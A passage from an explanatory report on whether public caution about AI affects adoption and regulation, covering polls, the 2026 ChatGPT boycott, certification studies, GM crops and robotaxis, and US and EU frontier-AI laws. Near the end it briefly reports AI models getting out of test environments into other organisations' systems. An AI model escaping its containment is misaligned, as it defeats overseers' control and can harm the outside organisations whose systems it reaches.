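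A single vote has as little effect as a single cancelled account, but voting takes very little effort, and a law would bind every company whether or not the voter kept her account. Polls are harder to interpret because answering them is also easy, so some people will say that AI should be tested without caring much about it.

The argument works less well for harms to the users themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. About 73 percent had used AI tools, so at least 28 percent of adults had used AI and expected it to do them more harm than good. They could avoid any harm from their own chatbots by no longer using them. Some may have stopped already, and others may have been thinking of AI they do not control, such as fake videos or an employer's software.

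People are generally more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Pew found that 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while 31 percent expected a negative effect on them personally. We would expect this gap if many people found AI useful and worried mainly about its wider consequences.

### Use that people do not choose

Some people use AI because their employer expects it. In the Rutgers survey, 44 percent of employed adults used AI for work, and 31 percent said that their job required it. If everyone whose job required AI did use it for work, about seven in ten of those who used AI for work were required to. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us".

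Other people come across AI in products they already use. Sixty percent of adults in Pew's survey read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10 percent were not sure whether they did. Fewer adults use chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, 38 percent read the summaries and 23 percent use chatbots, so at least 15 percent of this age group read AI-written text but don't use chatbots.

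When an employer or a search company chooses AI on people's behalf, rising adoption is a poor guide to what people want, and cautious people have less power to slow it on their own.

### The ChatGPT boycott

People who choose their own chatbot can often switch companies easily, so caution might affect which product they use even if they do not give up AI. An unusually well-measured test of this came in early 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 28 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Some social media users urged people to abandon ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

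*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the market research firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent in one day, and from 28 February to 3 March they averaged 200 percent above the previous month's rate. The number of people using the app changed much less. Daily US users fell by 13 percent on 28 February, but that was a Saturday, when many people do not work. Compared with the previous week, the fall was only 2 percent.

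How long the effect lasted depends on the measure. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days, from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT led every day afterwards. Removals of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about 200 percent above average, so the wave of departures lasted at least two weeks. When ChatGPT returned to the top of Apple's US download chart, 9to5Mac (2026) called the backlash "short-lived".

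Claude kept growing after the protest. Its share of the US market rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May 2026, and Sensor Tower thinks that many people who removed ChatGPT switched to it. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's at the time of the protest, so if just 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 percent.

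It is hard to say how much of the later change the protest caused. Three weeks before the Pentagon deal, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was already losing market share to Google and others. 9to5Mac cites an estimate that ChatGPT's share of daily US users fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January. Pearl mentions other possible reasons for the decline, including new ads in ChatGPT and OpenAI's turn towards business customers.

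QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, says that 4 million people have joined. Even if all of them stopped using ChatGPT, it would lose less than half a percent of its users. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users in June. That number had grown by 62 percent in a year. The protest seems to have moved some customers from one frontier developer to another without visibly reducing AI use overall.

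The ChatGPT boycott was not mainly about the safety of models. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an argument for the boycott that cites an OpenAI executive's donation to a pro-Trump group, the company's government contracts, and its spending against politicians who try to regulate AI. Only the complaint about spending against regulation comes close to a demand for safety requirements. Customers might react differently to a company that released a model without testing it, especially if the model then harmed someone.

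## Do safety requirements put buyers off or win them over?

If a law makes companies test their models before release, the models may arrive later and cost more, and fewer people may buy them. But testing could also reassure people who cannot judge an AI system for themselves, so that more of them buy. Which effect is larger depends on how many people now stay away because they cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

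### The economics of hidden quality

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose a safe AI assistant is worth $100 a year to a buyer and an unsafe one $20, but buyers cannot tell them apart. If half the assistants on sale are safe, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $60. If a safe assistant costs $70 a year to provide, its maker will lose money and withdraw. Only unsafe assistants will be left, and buyers who realise this will pay no more than $20.

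With these numbers, safe makers can stay in business only if at least 62.5 percent of the assistants on sale are safe, the share at which the average value reaches the $70 cost of providing a safe one. A trusted certificate costing $10 per customer would keep them in business below that share, because a certified assistant would cost $80 to provide and could sell for up to $100. But if nine in ten assistants were already safe, buyers would pay up to $92 without a certificate, and the $10 would mostly be an extra cost. A requirement can therefore raise sales when buyers distrust the assistants on sale, but lower sales when they already trust them.

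*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers distrust AI, and that companies that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that only claim to be responsible. It proposes independent certification like the car industry's, where buyers rely on safety tests rather than the dealer's word.

The argument that safety requirements win buyers over applies best to harms that fall on the buyer, such as leaked files or wrong tax advice. Tests of frontier models focus on dangers that threaten users and non-users alike, so passing them might do little to increase sales, even if most voters want the tests.

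### Do buyers behave as the theory predicts?

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this in an artificial market. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw no information about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy score. One group, in a market with many poor systems, also saw a data quality score, which indicated how well a system would perform on new cases.

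Without any information, people adjusted their use of AI to how many systems were bad, but not enough. They used it too little when few systems were bad and too much when most were. The accuracy score helped them choose better systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, but they did not delegate decisions any more often. Even the fully informed group delegated only about 58 percent of its decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and so earned about a fifth less than it would have by delegating all of them.

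If real buyers behave like this, a disclosure rule would usefully move them from bad AI products to good ones, but it wouldn't increase the number who use AI.

A liability rule might reassure buyers without making them wait, because a customer who knows that the seller must fix any problem has less need to know in advance whether the product is safe. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experimental markets for expert services, in which customers cannot judge the quality of a repair or treatment even after paying for it. The markets worked much better when a liability rule forced experts to solve the customer's problem. Without an enforceable rule, bringing in AI experts could substantially reduce what consumers earned.

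### What labels and certificates do

Several studies have tested whether a seal of approval makes people more willing to use AI. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) showed Swiss adults a label that companies receive after an independent audit. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) had American patients choose between versions of an imaginary smartwatch app that detects irregular heartbeats. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked people in Germany how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance they would let investment software manage.

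| Trial | Participants | Reassurance | Effect on stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski, high-stakes uses | 302 | Audit label | Willingness rose from 53 to 61 out of 100 |
| Scharowski, low-stakes uses | Same 302 | Audit label | Willingness rose from 72 to 76 out of 100 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 340 | Regulatory approval | Patients chose the app 13 points more often |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520, including a group with a human adviser | Certificate | Average investment of €54,500, against €51,700 without it (not significant) |

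The Swiss label helped most with medical diagnosis, hiring and loans, where people were most reluctant to use AI. The Economics Observatory cites a YouGov poll in which only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI in financial services. Participants in the label study were still less willing to use labelled AI for these serious purposes than unlabelled AI for choosing music or planning a route. They also rated the AI both before and after seeing the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

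Patients in the American trial had to pick one of two apps, so the 13 points measure which app they preferred, not whether they would use one at all. When patients judged a single app, details about approval, accuracy, a doctor's oversight and the app's advantages over ordinary care increased trust and intention to use it, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 to 1.7. Approval mattered much more to patients who read health information easily (20 points) than to those who found it harder (6 points). About 78 percent of the sample had a university degree, so the average effect on the general public would probably be smaller.

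It made no detectable difference to patients whether the maker promised to look for faults in advance or only to respond to them. If buyers respond to official approval but ignore what it requires, a light test might reassure them as well as a demanding one. Companies would then have a commercial reason to support approval but little commercial reason to make it strict.

Tausch and colleagues put people in separate groups, so nobody could compare the certified software with the uncertified version. A mathematical proof that the software respected clients' preferences also made no significant difference to how much people invested, which averaged €56,000. Individual investments varied so widely that the study could have missed a small effect. The researchers also told participants that the certificate did not guarantee that the software worked correctly, a warning that an advertisement would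 probably leave out. Participants' trust changed much more when they learned whether the investment had made or lost money.

Other trials have also had mixed results. Pfeuffer found that people had a stronger intention to use imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, and put a higher price on them, when the products had better traffic-light ratings for trustworthiness. But in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, just calling a car's AI "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people intended to use it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions a possible explanation, that labels help most with products people trust moderately and do little for those they trust a lot or hardly at all. If so, a label would do more for a little-known medical tool than for ChatGPT.

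A label can also put buyers off products that lack it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which certification labels raised trust in AI and intention to use it, especially when the label listed the standards the system had met. But after seeing a labelled system, people trusted unlabelled ones less and were less inclined to use them. A voluntary scheme might therefore mainly shift customers from uncertified companies to certified ones, with little change in total use. A compulsory scheme would avoid this because every product on sale would have the label.

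Warnings about a chatbot's flaws do not put people off much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Warnings about this tendency lowered their stated likelihood of returning by a small amount, 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, and left the chatbot's advice about as influential.

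Nearly all these results come from asking people what they would do with products that mostly do not exist. When Erlei and colleagues recorded people's actual choices, better information did not increase overall use. The gains from labels in the other trials are therefore best read as upper limits on how much certification would increase adoption.

### Trust in general

Surveys suggest that distrust of AI is widespread, so there is plenty that certification could reduce. University of Melbourne researchers and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and over half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In the 2023 edition of the study, which covered 17 countries, three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurance mechanisms such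 as monitoring or ethics certification were in place. Respondents gave nothing up by agreeing, so this is weaker evidence than the trials.

Distrust of AI is also associated with low use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on a November 2025 poll of 1,090 American adults. Among people who used AI every day in their personal lives, 80 percent had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20 percent of those who never used it. NORC thinks trust and use reinforce each other, though it had asked about trust only once.

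The same figures imply that about a fifth of American adults use AI despite having little or no trust in it, so trust is not necessary for adoption. Only about one in thirteen trusts it but never uses it. The group that certification might win over is the roughly 30 percent who neither trust AI nor use it, but many of them are not interested in it, as their reasons for avoiding chatbots showed.

People also have to know about a safety law for it to reassure them. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a survey of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, which represents German testing and certification companies. The survey also found that 68 percent had little or no confidence that government policy would limit the risks of AI. The association's members would profit from more certification, but that seems unlikely to have affected whether people had heard of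 the law. A familiar mark on the product would probably reassure more buyers than a law would.

### Why firms hold back

Firms have more reason than consumers to want assurance, since they can be sued for an AI system's mistakes. The British doctors who named the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier faced the same risk. But in official surveys of businesses, safety is seldom the main obstacle to adopting AI.

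In the winter of 2023–24, the US Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI why they had none. By far the most common reason was that AI did not apply to their business. Privacy worries, fear of bias and legal restrictions were all much less common. Only about one American firm in twenty used AI at the time, so many of the others had probably never looked into it. Firms that see no use for AI have no reason to worry about who has tested it.

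Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks only firms that considered AI and decided against it why they did so. Lack of expertise is the leading reason, but uncertainty about the legal consequences and concern about data protection are also common. These firms are closer to buying, so their answers are better evidence of what a safety requirement might change. A regulator's approval would not lead a roofing company to start using AI, but it might persuade a recruitment agency worried about discrimination claims.

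However, "legal uncertainty" can support either side of the argument. One firm may mean that the AI Act is complicated and it fears a fine, in which case repealing rules would help. Another may mean that no law covers who pays when the software makes a mistake, in which case it needs more rules. Both firms might be happy with clear rules, but neither would be happy to wait a long time for legislators to finish the rules they have promised.

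Differences within the EU suggest that the AI Act is not the main influence on adoption. According to Eurostat, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, so use grew quickly after the Act came into force. The share was about 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania. The Act may have slowed adoption across the EU, but it applies in both countries and so cannot explain the gap between them. Differences in skills, firm size and type of work are more likely explanations.

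Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would expect this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in what AI can do. They name regulation as one bottleneck, along with professional norms, organisational inertia and political resistance. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials could be faster, and they criticise both people who ignore such obstacles and people who treat them as fixed.

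If they are right, a short delay before release may matter less than it seems. Suppose a hospital needs eighteen months to train staff and rewrite its procedures before it can use a new model. A three-month delay would barely postpone its use of the model if it could do most of this work while regulators test the model. If it had to wait for the release to begin, it would start using the model three months later, which is still a small part of the total wait.

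Kapoor and colleagues present this as a premise for future research, not as a finding. Organisational delay and caution about safety are also hard to separate. Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats safety as a major reason why AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work. A hospital committee that takes a year to approve a diagnostic tool may be spending that time checking that the tool is safe, even though the delay looks like bureaucracy.

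### Genetically modified crops and robotaxis

Public fear greatly reduced the use of one earlier technology, genetically modified (GM) crops. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Shoppers were hostile, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products, and in 1999 several governments said they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. Public opinion is the best explanation for the halt, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed some of the stalled applications favourably.

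Stricter rules did not win buyers back. The new labelling law took effect in 2004 and approvals resumed, but most supermarkets still kept GM food off their shelves, and European farmers outside Spain and Portugal grew very little of it. The label identified products with GM ingredients but included no statement that anybody had found them safe, and many shoppers took it as a warning. European livestock farmers went on importing millions of tonnes of GM soya for feed, and shoppers bought the meat, which needed no GM label.

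In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

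Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits. In March 2024 another Californian regulator let it expand, despite objections from local officials. Waymo's paid rides in the United States rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. Kapoor and colleagues still see resistance to self-driving cars as an obstacle, given that the cars are safer than human drivers. But the suspension ended one company's service without stopping the technology, and Waymo may have benefited from operating under a regulator that had shown it would act.

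The two cases differ partly in who could see a benefit. Robotaxi passengers got a ride, often one they enjoyed. Early GM crops resisted insects or weedkiller, which helped farmers and seed companies but gave shoppers nothing they would notice. Chatbots are more like robotaxis in this respect, since users get the benefit within seconds.

Adoption also depended on what substitutes buyers had. European shoppers could easily avoid GM food because ordinary food was next to it on the shelf. Livestock farmers had no equally cheap source of protein, so they kept buying GM soya. In San Francisco, Cruise's passengers could switch to Waymo, so some of the demand stayed with robotaxis. Caution therefore reduces the use of a technology most when the easiest substitute doesn't use that technology. A chatbot user's easiest substitute is usually another chatbot, but a hospital that distrusts diagnostic software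 can keep relying on its radiologists.

The regulators also had different powers. California issued permits company by company, so it could punish Cruise without deciding the future of self-driving cars. In Europe, each approval of a GM crop needed broad agreement among national governments, and enough of them objected to prevent it. Applications could wait for years without anyone formally rejecting them. A requirement to test frontier models would carry the same risk if the body in charge could be blocked from deciding. Even so, approval alone did not create a consumer market. The EU has had a working approval process since 2004 and has authorised many GM products for import, mostly for animal feed, but its shoppers, who still gain nothing obvious from GM food, continue to avoid it.

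## How much of the demand has become law?

In polls, large majorities want frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and two American states have passed laws requiring it. No American statute requires a frontier model to pass a safety test before release, though support for mandatory testing is also high. The European Union has gone further but has postponed part of its law.

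### What the laws can do

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes, it banned unreasonably risky releases |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, it requires disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it requires disclosure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Not in advance, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
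| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, for a product such as hiring software |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | No, developers submit models voluntarily |

SB 1047 came closer than any other American measure to what poll respondents describe. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would not have needed official approval before a release, but California's attorney general could have asked a court to stop one.

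Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which was also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It kept the requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the ban on risky releases. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

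New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, banned the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In both New York and California, legislators voted for a rule that could have stopped a release, and the governor kept it out of the law.

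Even SB 53, a transparency law that Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls "relatively light touch", passed almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. The article expresses doubt that legislators who needed that long will produce binding rules within a year or two, which is when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects much more powerful AI.

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models, reduce any serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They do not need permission to release a model, but if the European Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A company that expects such an order has a reason to test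 more before launch, which could delay the release.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and education, are much closer to the approval people say they want. A supplier must show that its product meets the requirements before selling it, though in most cases the supplier does the assessment itself. A human must also be able to oversee the product's decisions. The rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. The rules address one of the public's clearest preferences, since very few Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI alone decide who gets a job or a loan.

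### A voluntary system in Washington

The main federal measure is an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

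The 30 days therefore come before a staged release, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners get the model. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, which is nearly the opposite of what most poll respondents favour.

The order's tests are also narrower than the concerns in the polls, since they cover cyber capabilities while respondents also worry about bioweapons and loss of control. The order was motivated by security rather than by the polls. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), it was an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defences after models such as Anthropic's Mythos revealed alarming software vulnerabilities.

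Outsiders cannot easily check how the system works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that they had not published it by 10 September.

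A voluntary system can still become hard to refuse. The law firm Taft warned developers in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation might become an industry norm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reports that the Commerce Department approved the launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran extra tests, although no binding release standards existed. The government was using a power to delay releases that Congress had not debated and the president's order had disclaimed.

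The second federal measure is an agreement. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
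- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could release several models before its auditor reported on any of them.

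A voluntary test may have little effect on a release, as a British case shows. The UK's AI Security Institute has usually tested new models before the public gets them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The companies had already launched the models on 22 September. The institute had no legal right to see them first, so the missing test did not delay the launches.

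### How often does the public get what it wants?

Demands with 80 percent support often fail to become law in the United States, on AI and on other issues. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. When at least 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the federal government adopted it within four years only about 43 percent of the time.

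A 43 percent chance of becoming law within four years works out to about 13 percent a year, if the chance is the same each year. At that rate, a proposal that popular has roughly a two-in-three chance of not being law after three years. Pollsters have found large majorities for AI safety rules since about 2023, so the lack of a federal testing law is fairly ordinary and does not show that politicians are unusually unresponsive to public opinion on this subject.

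Gilens and Page also tried to measure whose opinions influenced policy. They compared the preferences of people with average incomes, people in the top tenth by income and organised interest groups. The preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on what government did once Gilens and Page accounted for those of the other two groups. Affluent people and interest groups, especially business groups, had a substantial effect.

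Critics have argued that this understates the public's influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the original statistical method could miss average citizens' influence even when it was substantial.

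For AI, the disagreement about the rich matters less than the finding on interest groups. About 80 percent of the public favours safety rules, so most affluent people probably do too. The companies that would have to obey the rules are a more likely obstacle. The most useful part of the study here is its base rate for policy change, because critics mostly dispute who causes policy to change rather than how rarely it does.

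State governments are not necessarily more responsive. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), examined 39 policies and found that state law matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on issues that got more public attention.

### Attention and money

Changes in attention seem to explain the timing of AI bills better than changes in opinion do. In a January 2025 poll for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73 percent already favoured safety standards combined with approval by a government board, close to the 2026 results. Congress did very little about it that year. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI models broke into outside computer systems, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel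 US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the senators' motivation.

So public support may have been necessary to pass the bill, but it clearly wasn't enough. Incidents can make legislators act on an opinion that voters have held for years, because ignoring it starts to look dangerous. Incidents can also persuade legislators directly, in which case public opinion contributed little.

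The lobbying over the June executive order was unusually visible. Trump was ready to sign an earlier version in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled the event after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

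The version he signed more than a week later cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The timing suggests that the lobbying mattered, though Lennett does not trace the cut to any one person. The May draft had already ruled out a licensing scheme, so at most the lobbying shortened a voluntary review by 60 days.

There is also lobbying for stricter rules. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Amodei wants legislation that would let a federal body decide when developers must pause. Because the industry is split, Gilens and Page's results do not clearly predict which side will win.

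The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that a rule is hard to pass when its costs fall on a few organisations and its benefits are spread over everyone. This suggests that opponents of mandatory testing have an advantage, because a handful of developers would pay for the tests and can afford full-time lobbyists, while each voter would gain a small reduction in a risk that may never materialise. Wilson thought that such rules usually pass after a scandal or crisis, when a politician or campaigner takes up the issue. Wiener played that role for SB 1047, but no AI disaster had yet happened.

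### Who gets to decide?

In the American system of government, one person or body can stop a popular proposal at many points. A testing bill has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

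States can pass their own AI laws, and a law in one large state can affect customers everywhere because developers rarely make a separate model for California. Developers therefore have a strong interest in federal preemption. If Congress replaced state laws with a weaker federal one, the public could lose safety requirements it had won in California or New York.

So far Congress has refused to suspend state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have suspended some of them for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

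The administration has tried the courts instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but an order in late 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The department then joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns decisions such as hiring, so a victory for xAI would not by itself remove the frontier laws in California and New York, though it might make other states more hesitant to pass their own.

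Trump voters in Republican states generally oppose preemption, according to an Institute for Family Studies survey mentioned in Transformer.

### The 2026 midterms

AI was a more visible issue in the November 2026 elections than in any earlier ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a campaign defined partly by a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. But most voters put the economy or the state of democracy first, and the backlash included people angry about their electricity bills as well as people who wanted models tested.

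Technology companies and investors spent heavily. Leading the Future, which wants one light national framework instead of state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Google and Meta put $10 million into California Leads, a group for state races.

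Policy is a better measure of what this money achieved than the candidates' results. Campaign groups like to back favourites, who would often have won anyway, and many of the advertisements in the spring primaries were about immigration or Trump and did not mention AI. A group that thought opposition to AI rules was popular would presumably have advertised it. Leading the Future's main goal is for Congress to preempt state law, which Congress has not done.

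In September, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that AI regulation would be a top priority, and his party went on to win the House. About two weeks after the election, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that members of both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety in November.

Democrats had already offered several plans. In October, for example, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

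*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposed bills that would go much further than any American law in force. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
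| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

MONITOR fits the polls on approval most closely, and its use of independent testers suits a public that trusts outside experts more than the government. SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor, and it would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The incidents that alarmed Congress mostly happened before release, so a rule that applied only when customers got a model would have come too late to prevent most of them. Mascellino describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got from test environments into other organisations' systems, and similar disclosures by Meta and OpenAI.

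None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Trump could veto any of them, and one Republican sponsor is far short of the support needed for a two-thirds majority to override him. Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in June 2027, developers would not face its main requirements until December 2028. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

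### Why data centres are different

Opponents of data centres have stopped far more than advocates of model testing. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed up to March 2025. In the following three months it counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed. These totals overstate the computing power lost, because they include the full announced value of each project and a delayed project may still go ahead. The record number of cancellations in early 2026 suggests opposition has continued to grow.

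The main reason is that a data centre needs local permission. It may require rezoning, water or a grid connection, and a seven-member council can refuse. Opponents need a majority of that council, while advocates of a federal testing law need Congress and the president. The burdens of a data centre also fall on people who live near each other and can fill a public meeting. By Wilson's reasoning, they should organise much more easily than people who share a small risk from an untested model.

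Local opposition can keep a data centre out of a city without ending the project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to how much water and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needed much less water.

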